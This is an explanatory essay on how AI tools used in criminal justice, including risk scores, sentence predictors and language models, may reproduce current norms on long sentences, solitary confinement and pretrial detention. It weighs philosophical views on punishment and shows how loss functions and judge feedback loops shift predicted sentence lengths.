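# How AI used in criminal justice takes on present norms of imprisonment

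## Three confinement practices and the AI systems that bear on them

Courts, prisons and lawyers in many countries use computer programs to help them make decisions about imprisonment and detention. Some of these programs estimate the chance that the police will arrest a person again. Others predict the sentence a court would give. More recently, courts, prisons and lawyers have also used general AI systems, which answer questions and draft text, for research and writing. Most of these programs learned from records of what people, including courts, had already done. The court and prison records reflect confinement norms, which are shared standards, in law or in practice, about who may be locked up, for how long and in what conditions. A program that learns from these records may also learn the norms. This matters most where people dispute the norms, as they do with long prison sentences,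 solitary confinement and detention before trial.

Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026) puts the number of people in prison worldwide at 11.7 million on any given day. Imprisonment rates vary widely between countries. National figures in Fair and Walmsley's *World Pre-trial/Remand Imprisonment List* work out at about 542 prisoners per 100,000 people in the United States and about 54 in Norway, a tenfold gap between two rich democracies.

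### Long sentences

There is no agreed threshold for a long prison sentence. The clearest cases are life sentences, under which the state may hold a person until death. Most countries that use them allow parole, so a board or court can release the prisoner after a minimum term. Penal Reform International counts at least 144 countries with life sentences that allow parole. Life without parole rules out release by a parole board. Researchers also count "virtual life" sentences, fixed terms of 50 years or more, which few adults would outlive.

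The best world estimate, based on data from 2014, is that about half a million people were serving formal life sentences, a category that excludes virtual life sentences. The number is probably higher now, since several large countries have added to it. The number of life-sentenced prisoners rose from 31,632 in 2000 to 75,040 in 2023 in India, and from fewer than 700 in 1995 to more than 18,500 by 2022 in South Africa.

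*A Matter of Life* (Nellis and Barry, 2025), a census of life sentences in the United States, counted 194,803 people serving life in 2024, one in six prisoners. Of these, 97,160 were serving life with the possibility of parole, 56,245 life without parole, and 41,398 virtual life. The country has about 4% of the world's population and, by Nellis and Barry's estimate, 83% of the people serving life without parole. Between 2020 and 2024, the American prison population fell by 13%, but the number serving life fell by only 4%, and the number serving life without parole rose slightly.

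England and Wales have a close equivalent, the whole life order, and about 70 people were subject to one in March 2025. Norway has no life sentence. Its ordinary maximum is 21 years, although courts can impose preventive detention on people they consider dangerous and extend it for as long as they think the danger lasts.

### Solitary confinement

The Mandela Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, define solitary confinement as holding a prisoner alone for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. Scoop's *United States*, a news report on American prisons, summarises these rules, which permit the practice only in exceptional circumstances. They do not accept "prolonged" solitary confinement, meaning more than 15 days in a row, as a lawful sanction even where national law allows it.

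In the United States, solitary confinement is seldom part of a person's sentence. Prison staff impose it later, to punish people for breaking prison rules or to separate people they think are dangerous or in danger, usually without a judge reviewing the case.

American counts of people in solitary confinement differ by a factor of two and a half or more. Taylor's *New Report Estimates U.S. Prisons Hold Nearly 50,000 People in Solitary Confinement* gives a Yale Law School research centre's estimate of between 41,000 and 48,000 people in July 2021, based on a survey that 34 state prison systems and the federal one answered. In the median system, about 3% of prisoners were in isolation, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Calculating Torture* (2023), from the watchdog group Solitary Watch, estimated more than 122,000 on a given day. Prison Legal News attributes the gap mainly to what each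 study counted. The Yale figure covers only people isolated for 15 days or more in state and federal prisons, whereas the larger figure includes local jails and stays of any length. Even the larger figure omits group lockdowns, quarantines and units that isolate people under some other name. No newer national count seems to have replaced either.

There appears to be no worldwide count of people in solitary confinement. The closest substitute is the Global Torture Index, compiled by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT). OMCT's *Putting solitary confinement in the spotlight* reports that all 27 countries in the 2025 index used solitary confinement frequently, and that about half of them exceeded the 15-day limit or kept people in badly lit or permanently lit cells. Twenty-seven countries are too few to support a world total, but the findings suggest that solitary confinement, unlike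 life without parole, is not mostly an American practice.

### Pretrial detention

Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail before conviction. In the United States, cities and counties run jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial, while prisons hold people serving longer sentences after conviction. Many people in jail could legally go home until their trial but cannot afford bail, the sum a judge requires them to put up for release. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026) gives the median bail as $10,000, not far below a typical detainee's annual income.

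Fair and Walmsley found 3.09 million people in pretrial detention worldwide in data up to October 2025, or 32.4% of all prisoners in the countries with available figures. China publishes no figures, and they think it holds over 200,000 more pretrial detainees. Their count is slightly broader than the definition above because it includes people convicted but not yet finally sentenced.

The United States accounted for 467,600 of the total in 2023, or 138 per 100,000 residents. Norway had 888, or 16 per 100,000. Yet pretrial detainees made up a larger share of prisoners in Norway (29.5%) than in the United States (25.5%), because Norway has so few sentenced prisoners that even a small number of detainees makes up a large share. The share, which campaigners and newspapers tend to quote, can therefore mislead. A one-day count also doesn't capture turnover. Sawyer and colleagues put the American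 pretrial population at 465,000, including 426,000 in local jails, but people go to jail in the United States more than 7.6 million times a year.

### What punishment is for

Lawyers and philosophers usually give four purposes for punishment. Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong they did. Deterrence means preventing crime by making the person punished, or everyone else, fear the penalty. Incapacitation means preventing crime by keeping a person locked up, and any effect it has does not depend on what anyone fears or deserves. Rehabilitation aims to change the person through treatment, education or work so that they do not offend again.

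These purposes can support different decisions about the same prisoner. On a retributive view, a man of 60 who has served 30 years for murder may deserve to stay in prison. Incapacitation gives a much weaker reason to keep him there, since Nellis and Barry report that people released after life sentences reoffend at significantly lower rates than released prisoners in general. They add that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If so, deterrence also gives little reason to imprison him for a thirty-first year.

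Pretrial detention fits the list awkwardly because no court has convicted the accused, so there is nothing yet to punish. The usual grounds for detention are that the person might flee or commit a crime before the trial. Detaining someone to prevent a crime is incapacitation, applied here to a person the law presumes innocent. Solitary confinement can serve as a deterrent inside the prison or as further incapacitation, depending on why staff ordered it.

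### Three kinds of AI system

A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that scores a person's chance of a future event, such as rearrest, a missed court date or violence in prison. The inputs are mostly age, the current charge and the criminal record; some tools add interview answers about work, drug use or housing. The output is a number or a band such as "high". One example is the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, of England and Wales. *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024) describes how OASys has scored the risk of reoffending since the late 1990s and how judges see the score in the reports they read before sentencing. Freiberger also points out that OASys is hardly intelligent, because it is a fixed list of instructions that a person could follow by hand. Newer tools do the same job with weights learned from data.

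The meaning of a risk score depends on the event it predicts, usually rearrest, which is an imprecise measure of crime. Sawyer and colleagues note that within five years of release, police rearrest 69% of people who were imprisoned for a violent offence, but only 33% for another violent offence. A tool built to predict any rearrest would rate many people "high risk" whom a tool built to predict rearrest for a violent offence would not.

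Penal Reform International reports that prisons are increasingly using such tools to assess risks and needs. It cites authorities in the Chinese province of Fujian who say they use AI to build a "knowledge graph" of individual prisoners, predict behaviour and develop "control strategies". In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, has set up a task force on AI. In September 2026 it published Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, which includes a hypothetical case about AI tools for classifying state prisoners, that is, assigning them to security levels. Officially, all these tools are advisory, and a judge, a parole board or a prison official decides. The distinction between advice and decision weakens when a rule attaches a consequence to every score above a threshold.

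A sentence predictor outputs the sentence that courts would probably give. It takes in facts about the offence and the offender, either as coded variables or as the text of a case file, and returns a prison term or a range. Freiberger explains that the simplest way to build one is to train a model on past offenders, their offences and the sentences they received. If armed robbery has always brought ten years, the model will output ten years for the next armed robber. She was describing a proposal that lawyers and mathematicians had met to examine. Predictors remain less established in sentencing than risk scores, though courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began trying one in 2020. Judges there also made the final decision after receiving the program's recommendation.

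A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general AI system trained on large amounts of text. Its developers did not build it for sentencing, and it has no fixed set of inputs. A user can give it a police report, a whole case file or just a question, and it returns text, such as a summary, a draft motion, a guess at the sentence or an opinion on whether that sentence would be fair. So far, most people who use it in criminal justice work on cases before the judge rules. The task force's cases cover public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and who might use a general model for legal research, document review and drafting. They also cover police departments, some of which have begun to generate incident reports from body-camera audio. A lawyer or an officer signs the result, so the model's role is advisory. But a police report can shape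 the charge, and the charge is an input to the risk score, so a draft that nobody reads closely can affect both.

### Predicting, applying and endorsing

Critics who worry that a system has absorbed a norm of imprisonment can mean three things. The system may predict the norm, meaning that its output matches what courts do. It may apply the norm by recommending what the norm prescribes for a particular person. Or it may endorse the norm by calling the result right.

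In a hypothetical case, a court has just convicted a man of burglary for the third time, in an American state with a habitual offender law, which raises the penalty for people with earlier convictions. Courts there usually give 20 years. Such laws can produce far harsher sentences. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that a significant portion of the Americans serving life without parole were convicted of crimes such as robbery, burglary or drug offences, many of them sentenced under habitual offender laws. Sawyer and colleagues note that some laws class burglary as a violent crime if it happened at night or in a home, whether or not anyone was inside.

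A sentence predictor trained on that state's records will output about 20 years for a third burglary. That is correct as a prediction, but it isn't a judgment about what the crime deserves, because the predictor was trained only to match past sentences. If someone halved every sentence in the records and retrained it, it would output about ten years and match the new records just as well.

Suppose the court displays the same figure on the judge's screen under the heading "recommended sentence". The program is unchanged, but the people who chose that heading have turned its output into a way for the court to apply the norm. The man may now serve 20 years partly because other men did. Applying a norm does not require endorsing it. For example, a judge bound by a mandatory minimum sometimes imposes a term and calls it unjust in the same hearing.

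A sentence predictor cannot endorse a prison term, because it outputs only the term and not a judgement of it. A language model can output both. The burglar's lawyer might ask a model what the court will do and then whether that would be fair, and the answers might be "about 20 years" and "no, far too long". These answers are consistent, as they would be from an experienced colleague. Whether a model believes anything when it outputs a moral judgement is a separate question. Here, a model endorses a sentence if its answers describe the sentence as right without the model being told to take the court's side, and still do so when the user rewords the question.

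Each of these claims therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing a system's outputs with past sentences can show that it predicts them well, but high accuracy is not evidence that it approves of them. To find out whether it applies a norm, researchers have to examine what it recommends and whether it was instructed to follow local practice. Only its answers to direct questions about what is just, asked in several forms, are evidence of whether it endorses the norm.

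Risk assessment tools fit this scheme less neatly because they predict what the accused or the prisoner will do, rather than what the court will do. The burglar's score of seven out of ten does not specify a sentence. Somebody applies a norm of imprisonment when they decide that seven is high enough to hold him.

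## Whether present confinement practices are likely to be judged cruel

In a September 2010 newspaper essay, published in The Capital Times as *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked which current practices later generations would look back on with horror. He began with once-accepted practices such as slavery, wife-beating and lynching, and drew from that history three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation. First, people have already heard the arguments against it, as they had heard the case against slavery for centuries before abolition. Second, its defenders tend to invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead of making a moral argument. Third, its supporters engage in what Appiah called "strategic ignorance", avoiding facts that might trouble them, as people who wore slave-grown cotton did by not thinking about where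 it came from.

Appiah named four practices that future generations might condemn. The first was the American prison system, and the others were industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly and damage to the environment. He thought prisons showed every sign of such a practice, because the waste of life already troubles people, those who defend prison conditions talk about costs or the difficulty of reform, and most of the public avoids thinking about them. But he gave prisons only two paragraphs and did not distinguish the length of sentences from the conditions in which people serve them.

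### How well the signs fit

Solitary confinement fits the signs best. Critics have attacked it almost since prisons began using it, and Charles Dickens called it cruel after visiting a Philadelphia penitentiary in 1842. Prison staff usually defend it as necessary for order, which is the kind of defence Appiah had in mind. But keeping prisoners safe from one another is also a moral aim. Ignorance is easy to show too, since even American counts of people in isolation differ widely.

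Pretrial detention is a mixed case. Detaining a man who has threatened to kill a witness can be defended morally because it protects the witness's life. It is hard to find a moral argument for keeping a woman in jail because she cannot afford bail, when a richer person on the same charge would go free. The argument against holding her is as old as the presumption of innocence, and the usual defence is that courts need some way to make people come back for trial.

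Long sentences, at least those for murder, fit the pattern least well. The objections to them are familiar, but defenders answer in moral terms, saying that the killer deserves the sentence and that other people have a right to protection. Judges also pronounce the sentence openly in court, though people may avoid thinking about what comes later, when the prisoner is 70 and ill. Angela Davis, an American philosopher who campaigns against prisons, describes this kind of avoidance in *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003). She argues that people take prison for granted but are afraid to think about what happens inside.

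Appiah found his signs by looking at practices that people now condemn, so his method cannot show how often the same signs attach to practices that later generations went on accepting. Drinking alcohol had the same signs. Temperance campaigners had argued against it for a century, while drinkers appealed to custom and human nature and mostly did not dwell on the families that drink ruined. The United States imposed a constitutional ban in 1920 but repealed it in 1933, and most Americans today see nothing wrong with a glass of wine. Factory work for wages also had these signs. Socialists called it slavery, owners said no economy could run without it, and buyers did not ask about the mills. Later generations condemned child labour and unsafe machines but kept wage labour. People could likewise come to condemn some prison conditions but keep the institution.

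Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin*, a Catholic reply to Appiah, objected that abortion fits all his signs yet is missing from his list. Opposing sides can evidently each find the signs in what the other defends. The signs can also miss a practice that is later condemned. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was defending American slavery on moral grounds, as "a positive good". Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, noticed that needless suffering is not among the signs and guessed that Appiah took it for granted. Adding it would bring the test closer to cruelty, but much of the dispute about prison is over which suffering is needless. The signs are a good reason to examine a practice more closely, but a weak basis for predicting whether it will be condemned.

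### Three ways a norm can be mistaken

People who call a confinement norm mistaken may mean that it violates its own society's principles, that it is based on false beliefs about its effects, or that the values behind it are wrong.

Appiah pointed out in a Big Think interview, *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, that courts sentence people to incarceration, not to rape or AIDS. Americans who accept that principle already have a reason to object to prisons where both are common. The economist Glenn Loury also appealed to shared principles in Cato Unbound's *A Nation of Jailers* (2009), writing that the growth of American prisons should trouble anyone who professes to love liberty.

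A norm can rest on false beliefs about its effects. This happens when, for example, legislators lengthen sentences to reduce crime and the longer sentences do not reduce it. People with good values and consistent principles can make this mistake.

Wrong values are harder to expose than inconsistencies or factual errors. Anyone can compare a society's laws with its practice, and researchers can measure how a sentence affects crime, but neither would persuade someone who thinks a prisoner's suffering doesn't matter.

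In the Big Think interview, Appiah also said, wrongly, that the vast majority of American prisoners were there for non-violent drug offences. Lewis and Usmani (2022) report in *The Injustice of Underpolicing in America* that almost half of prisoners are held for violent offences such as murder, robbery, rape and assault. The error weakens his claim that most prisoners pose little danger, but not his point about rape and disease.

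### Retributivists who want shorter sentences

Many of the philosophers who revived retributive theory in the 1970s wanted milder punishment, despite the theory's reputation for harshness. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) collects their views. Jeffrie Murphy argued in 1979 that a society that consistently followed retributive theory would punish less and more decently. Singer argued in the same year that courts should reserve confinement for the most serious crimes and keep it relatively short. Both were accusing their society of punishing people more than they deserved while claiming to punish them as they deserved.

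Andreas von Hirsch, probably the most influential of these writers, held that even the most serious crimes should rarely carry more than five years in prison. Ryberg notes that by this standard even countries that use prison sparingly punish too much. Norway's ordinary maximum sentence, for example, is 21 years.

Von Hirsch's position in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* starts from blame. A fine differs from a tax of the same amount because the fine expresses disapproval. Punishment acknowledges to victims that someone violated their rights, and it addresses the offender as a person who can recognise a wrong and feel remorse. A harsher punishment expresses more blame, so equally serious crimes should bring equally severe punishments, and worse crimes harsher ones. This principle, called relative proportionality, ranks crimes but doesn't set the number of years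 for any of them. Von Hirsch accepts that nobody can tell by reflection whether an armed robber deserves two years or three.

He uses a different argument to limit the overall scale of punishment. If punishment only expressed blame, a solemn statement would be enough. The state adds prison because people are fallible and sometimes need a self-interested reason to obey the law as well as a moral one. As sentences grow, the threat crowds out the moral appeal, until the law treats people like a dog facing a raised stick, an image he takes from Hegel. This is a claim about values, so a government content to rule by threats would not be breaking any principle of its own.

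The argument supports moderation but not any particular sentence length. Someone could accept everything von Hirsch writes about blame and still think that ten years for murder leaves room for a moral appeal. Other retributivists set the penalty scale by matching the worst crime to the harshest punishment and working down, which can seem to justify severe sentences.

Lewis and Usmani tried the calculation and got very short sentences for crimes other than murder. They took life without parole, which they treat as about 40 years served, as the penalty for murder. They then measured the relative gravity of other crimes using economists' estimates of what people would pay to avoid becoming victims, which are about $7 million for a murder and less than $40,000 for an assault. On that scale, an assault warrants about 11 weeks in prison, a robbery three or four weeks and a car theft about 12 days.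 They admit that these numbers may seem radically counterintuitive. Willingness to pay is a doubtful measure of moral gravity, and many readers will reject the method because it gives three weeks for robbery. Even so, someone who thinks murderers deserve life and robbers deserve 20 years has to explain why robbery is half as bad as murder.

### Abolition and quarantine

Davis goes further than the retributivists and wants to end imprisonment altogether. Her book opens with the death penalty, which most countries have abolished, and few people now find it hard to imagine life without it. She wants readers to think about prison in the same way. To show how quickly a society can get used to more prisons, she cites California, which took more than a century to build its first nine state prisons and then opened nine more between 1984 and 1989.

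Politicians in the 1980s promised that longer and more certain imprisonment would make communities safe, but Davis says that the growth in prisons had little or no effect on official crime rates. She also objects to prison on moral grounds because, in her view, it lets a society put away people it does not want, disproportionately poor and Black, and so avoid dealing with racism and poverty. She rejects "prisonlike" replacements such as house arrest with electronic bracelets. Rather than a single substitute, she favors a range of changes, including better schools, free health care, and a justice system built on reparation and reconciliation. Her claim about crime rates is the easiest part of her argument to refute, since a modest preventive effect would be enough, but such an effect would not refute her moral objection.

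The philosopher Gregg Caruso would keep some confinement but give up punishment. In *Rejecting Retributivism*, Caruso (2023) denies that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer, because what people do ultimately results from causes or luck beyond their control. For readers who are not convinced, he argues more cautiously that anyone who deliberately inflicts severe harm owes a justification that meets a high standard of proof, and that the philosophical defences of free will are too contested to meet it. Both arguments challenge the value behind retribution. Caruso adds that courts cannot reliably measure how blameworthy a person is, so they fail by retribution's own standard. On effects, he argues that retributive punishment does little to rehabilitate.

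His alternative builds on an analogy by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. The state may quarantine a carrier of a dangerous disease, who has usually done nothing wrong, because others have a right to protect themselves. Caruso thinks the same right permits the state to confine a dangerous offender, whether or not the offender is to blame. But the state must use the least restrictive measure that works. Some minor crimes may justify no more than monitoring, just as a cold doesn't justify quarantine. The state must also try to rehabilitate the people it confines, and put most of its effort into addressing the causes of crime, such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

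The quarantine model gives mixed results for the three practices. A court could not impose life without parole in advance, because a person could be held only for as long as they were dangerous. But Caruso accepts indefinite confinement for a person whom nobody can rehabilitate, so a few people might be held longer than von Hirsch would allow. Prisons could isolate someone only if nothing milder would keep others safe. Pretrial detention is easier to justify under this model than under any theory of punishment, because the model confines people for being dangerous. This is also its most troubling feature, since a person can be dangerous without having committed a crime. Adopting the model would make the accuracy of risk scores much more important.

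Von Hirsch and Caruso disagree most sharply about what respect for an offender requires. Von Hirsch thinks a sanction without blame treats people as dangerous beasts, to be restrained or conditioned. Caruso thinks blame has no adequate justification, and a state that stops blaming people will treat them better. Someone who sides with von Hirsch will probably find indefinite quarantine crueller than a fixed term, even a fairly long one.

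### The case for prison and for severity

The simplest defence of long sentences is that some crimes deserve them. A murderer takes all the years the victim had left, and life imprisonment is the closest a state can come to matching that without an execution. Short sentences may also wrong the victim. Von Hirsch agrees that punishment should acknowledge what the offender did to the victim, but thinks a scale of mild sentences can do so as long as murder carries the most severe one. A defender of long sentences can answer that a victim's family will judge the sentence by its length, and is unlikely to take comfort from how it compares with the sentence for fraud.

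A defender of long imprisonment can also appeal to public safety. People released after life sentences reoffend at low rates, but a low rate still means some new victims. The defender can argue that someone who has already killed should bear that risk, even if that means more years in prison, because strangers did nothing to create it.

In *The Idea of Prison Abolition*, the philosopher Tommie Shelby answers Davis by arguing that prison has legitimate uses, including punishment. Wirts (2024) sets out his replies in a review with the same title. Davis argues that prisons dehumanise people. Shelby agrees that invasive searches, filth and violence do so, but says that a prison without them would still be a prison, and that quarantine shows confinement is not always wrong. Davis traces American prisons to slavery. Shelby replies that the central wrong of slavery was absolute and arbitrary power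 over another person, which due process can prevent. Davis also charges that prisons exist to subordinate Black people. Shelby answers that American schools and employers also reproduce racism, and that the remedy is to end the background injustice.

Shelby argues that people who cause others great harm cannot reasonably object to coercion that their own conduct prompted, if that coercion is necessary to prevent harm. Because of the necessity condition, he reserves prison for the most serious crimes, which he lists as murder, sexual assault and the most damaging white-collar offences. He calls existing American prisons "grossly unjust and inhumane". Wirts objects that Shelby shows each feature of prison could be harmless on its own, whereas real prisons combine them. Analysing the concept of a prison cannot settle whether an actual society can run such places without an intolerable risk of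 injustice, because that is partly a factual question.

Lewis and Usmani offer a different, partial defence of American practice. The United States has far more prisoners per resident than other rich countries, but it also has far more homicides. Relative to homicides, its prison population is only slightly above the median for developed countries, and its number of police officers is about a ninth of the median. In the published version of their essay, *The Injustice of Under-Policing in America*, they count roughly three prisoners for every American police officer, whereas other developed countries employ about three and a half officers for every prisoner.

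They conclude that the United States relies on severe punishment because it catches too few offenders. They estimate that if it moved money from prisons to police until the ratio between the two matched other countries', it would have about two million fewer prisoners, half a million more officers and some 4,000 fewer homicides a year, but also almost eight million more arrests. They allege a factual mistake about deterrence, because they think a high chance of arrest deters people better than a long sentence does. Their comparison depends on treating homicide as a measure of all serious crime. The criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins argued that American crime is deadlier than European crime but no more common. If Zimring and Hawkins are right, American imprisonment looks less ordinary for the country's level of serious crime.

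The scholars cited here who defend prison do not defend current American sentences. This may be partly because the people who argue for harsh punishment in public life are legislators, prosecutors and victims' relatives, few of whom publish in academic journals.

Still, agreement between people who start from opposed theories is better evidence about a practice than Appiah's signs. The views of von Hirsch, Caruso and Shelby all count against a 20-year sentence for a third burglary. Von Hirsch would give a first offender a modest discount that lapses with repetition, so a third burglary would bring only the ordinary penalty for burglary. Caruso would look for something less restrictive than prison, and burglary is not on Shelby's list. Von Hirsch and Caruso disagree about someone who has murdered several people. Caruso could hold that person until death, while von Hirsch would find even ten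 years hard to justify. Later generations therefore seem more likely to call long sentences for burglary cruel than long sentences for murder.

### What the public thinks, and the chance of a harsher future

For most of the past half century, majorities of Americans have told pollsters that courts are not harsh enough. Answers to such a general question may reflect the crimes that make the news. When researchers describe a case in detail, people often choose sentences close to those judges impose, and sometimes milder ones.

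Von Hirsch relies on public opinion surveys in which people largely agree on which crimes are worse than others. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, doubts that this agreement shows what anyone deserves. People who say that murderers should get life may have judged the matter independently, or they may have learned that this is the sentence murderers get. Brooks compares such learned views to party loyalty, which people often pick up from their families. He notes that some of the early studies von Hirsch cited had questioned judges, police officers and students, who had some knowledge of how courts already sentence. People can also agree on a life sentence for different reasons, one because the killer deserves it and another because it might deter crime.

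If Brooks is right, public support for a sentence, like a sentence predictor's output, is weak evidence that the sentence is just, because both may only repeat past practice. Public support would then tend to follow changes in the law as well as cause them, and a poll taken today would be little help in predicting what people will think after 50 years under different laws.

Opinion will not necessarily become more lenient. Niskanen Center's *On Crime and Punishment* reports that the American prison population has grown every year since 2021, after a decade of decline, so the 13% fall between 2020 and 2024 must have come at the start of that period. Longer history does not show steady progress towards leniency either. Appiah's list of past horrors includes wife-beating and lynching, which the state punished too little. Later generations decided that the victims mattered more than their ancestors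 had thought, and wanted the perpetrators in prison.

A later generation might also think that courts now treat some crimes too lightly. Shelby's short list of offences that justify prison includes the worst white-collar crimes, and that generation might agree with him about how serious they are. It might also object more to the number of offenders who are never sentenced than to the sentences themselves. Lewis and Usmani find that American police make 0.56 homicide arrests for every homicide, compared with about one in the median developed country.

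## Programs that predict sentences from past sentences

The developers of a sentence predictor adjust it until its outputs come close to the sentences that courts gave. They can do this without anyone judging which of those sentences were fair. They do have to choose what counts as close, and that choice can make the predicted sentences longer or shorter.

### From case facts to a prison term

Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, built a predictor for one Chinese offence, intentional injury. They took 87,588 judgments in minor injury cases and 9,228 in serious ones from China's public database of court decisions for 2019 to 2024, and turned the facts of each case into numbers. The program combines these in the order that Chinese sentencing guidelines prescribe:

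term = (a + b·x₁ + c·x₂) × (1 + p₁v₁) × (1 + p₂v₂) × … × (1 + q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + e)

Here a is the legal starting point in months, and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of seriously and slightly injured victims. The v's are 13 factors that courts apply first, such as being under 18 or having played a minor part in the crime. The u's are 22 others, including confession, compensation and a criminal record. The program estimates the weights b, c, p and q from past sentences. The last term, e, comes from a small neural network, a flexible formula that can pick up influences on judges that the law does not mention. Finally, the program restricts the result to the legal range, which Dai and colleagues set at 6 to 36 months for minor injuries and 36 to 120 months for serious ones.

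In an example with invented weights, a serious injury starts at 36 months and the harm done adds 6, making 42. The offender's minor part takes off 20%, leaving 33.6 months, and a confession takes off another 10%, leaving about 30. But the minimum for serious injury is 36 months, so the program outputs 36. It cannot output a community sentence, because its only output is a number of months, never fewer than six.

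To find the real weights, the software starts from rough estimates and predicts the terms in four-fifths of the cases. A loss function turns the gaps between predicted and actual terms into a single number, the penalty. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this for 30 passes through the data. Dai and colleagues' penalty is mainly the error as a share of the actual term, so an error of six months counts as 50% on a one-year sentence and 10% on a five-year sentence.

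On the remaining fifth of the cases, Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.66% for minor injuries and 95.25% for serious ones. Each figure is 100% minus the average percentage error, not the share of cases the program got right. Any error within two months or 20% of the actual term, whichever is larger, counts as zero, so a prediction of six years for someone who got five is treated as perfect. They chose this margin to reflect judges' discretion. They also ran the training from ten random starting points and kept the best result, which probably inflates the reported accuracy a little.

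The guideline formula without the neural network scored 80.69% and 90.59%, so it accounts for most of the full program's score. The full program scores five or six points higher, partly because it matches habits of the courts that the guidelines leave out. Some of those habits may be sensible and others prejudiced, but matching either kind lowers the program's penalty in training.

### How the loss function affects severity

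Suppose courts gave five people prison terms of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 120 months for the same offence, and the recorded facts of the five cases are identical. The program receives the same input for each case, so it predicts the same term for all five. The best prediction depends on how the developers measure error. The table gives the total error over the five cases for three possible predictions.

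| Predicted term | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the actual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10,080 | 144 | 2.63 |
| 36 months | 7,920 | **132** | 3.45 |
| 48 months | **7,200** | 144 | 4.93 |

With squared error, the program predicts 48 months, the mean, because squaring gives a large miss on the ten-year sentence a lot of weight. With absolute error, it predicts 36, the median, and would still do so if the longest sentence were 20 years instead of ten. With the share-of-term measure, which Dai and colleagues use, it predicts 24. Under this measure, a prediction of 24 months is off by 100% for the person who got 12 and by 80% for the person who got 120. The prediction comes out low because overshooting a short sentence counts more than undershooting a long one.

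Changing the loss function can thus double the predicted sentence, even when the law, the facts and the records stay the same. The effect is smaller in a real system, because the inputs explain many of the differences between cases and the loss function matters only for the rest. But for many offences, courts give a few very long terms, which usually make the mean higher than the median.

Developers have not settled on one measure of error. *LegalChainReasoner* (2025) uses absolute and squared error, *MultiJustice* (2025) uses the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual prison terms, and *JPO* (2026) uses a relative error. These measures are for testing finished programs, but a developer who keeps the best-scoring version will shift the severity of predicted sentences in the same way as a loss function does.

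Other developers sort prison terms into bands and score a program only on whether it picks the right band. *LegalChainReasoner* objects that the bands' edges are often arbitrary and that bands hide differences between cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained a language model to output an exact term but rewarded it for the sentence only if the term fell in the right one of ten bands. If the five example terms fell in five different bands, the model would receive the same average reward for answering 12 months as for answering 120.

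Chen and colleagues' system picked the right band in 46.18% of cases in one Chinese dataset and 44.29% in another. These figures aren't directly comparable with Dai and colleagues' 95%, because Chen and colleagues' system reads a written description of the facts and covers 42 charges instead of one, and its near misses count as errors.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how leniency can count as an error. A man named Deng cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber, then confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. The court sentenced him to three years. Their system also predicted three years, because it looked up the guidelines for Hunan province, which class 50,000 yuan as a "huge" amount. An older program missed the local rule and suggested one to two years, which was wrong as a prediction. Accuracy scores don't measure whether that would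 have been a better sentence for Deng.

Chen and colleagues followed earlier researchers in removing every case that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term. A program trained on the remaining cases has no examples of a court deciding against prison. Their main dataset is CAIL2018, which *JPO* warns draws on relatively early judgments and may not reflect recent cases, so a new program trained on it can reproduce sentencing habits from years ago.

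### When judges follow the prediction

Suppose a court shows its judges the figure of 48 months, and each judge moves halfway towards it. The five terms become 30, 36, 42, 48 and 84 months. The gap between the longest and the shortest falls from 108 months to 54, and the mean stays at 48. But the person who would have served the one lenient sentence, 12 months, now serves 30.

If the program had shown the judges the median of 36 months and they had moved halfway toward it, the mean sentence would have fallen to 42 months. With the share-of-term prediction of 24 months, the same move would have lowered it to 36. The loss function can therefore affect how long people spend in prison, at least where judges take the predictions seriously.

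The new sentences then become training data. A program retrained on them with squared error will again predict 48 months, but its average error falls from 28.8 months on the original sentences to 14.4 on the new ones. The program appears twice as accurate because judges have moved their sentences towards its prediction.

How much this loop narrows the range of sentences depends on the judges. If they come to regard the new terms as right and move halfway again in each round, the longest and shortest sentences will differ by about three days after ten rounds. If each judge starts every case from their original inclination, the gap stays at 54 months. Real courts would probably fall somewhere in between. In both versions, the recent records contain no 12-month sentence, so a defence lawyer arguing for one has no recent case to cite.

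Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales*, calls sentencing guided by such records "path-dependent and descriptive". He still thinks judges should have them, because a judge can explain why the present case differs from earlier ones, and a legislature can step in. He favours a searchable database in which judges look up similar cases and read why colleagues decided as they did. A judge who searched it would find the 12-month sentence and the reasons for it, while a judge who saw only "48 months" would not know the shorter sentence existed.

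### Chiao's case for prediction

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposed a tool of this kind in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018). He wanted to address judges' wide discretion over what counts as a proportionate sentence, which can make a person's punishment depend on which judge hears the case. Ryberg cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

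In the scheme Ryberg describes, a court system first collects many cases with the sentences that judges thought appropriate. A judge with a new case enters the relevant facts, and the program returns a prediction, which Chiao calls a "snapshot of the central tendency" of what colleagues have done. The judge may depart from it, and should if the case is highly unusual. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence, to prevent rubber-stamping. The new sentence then goes into the database.

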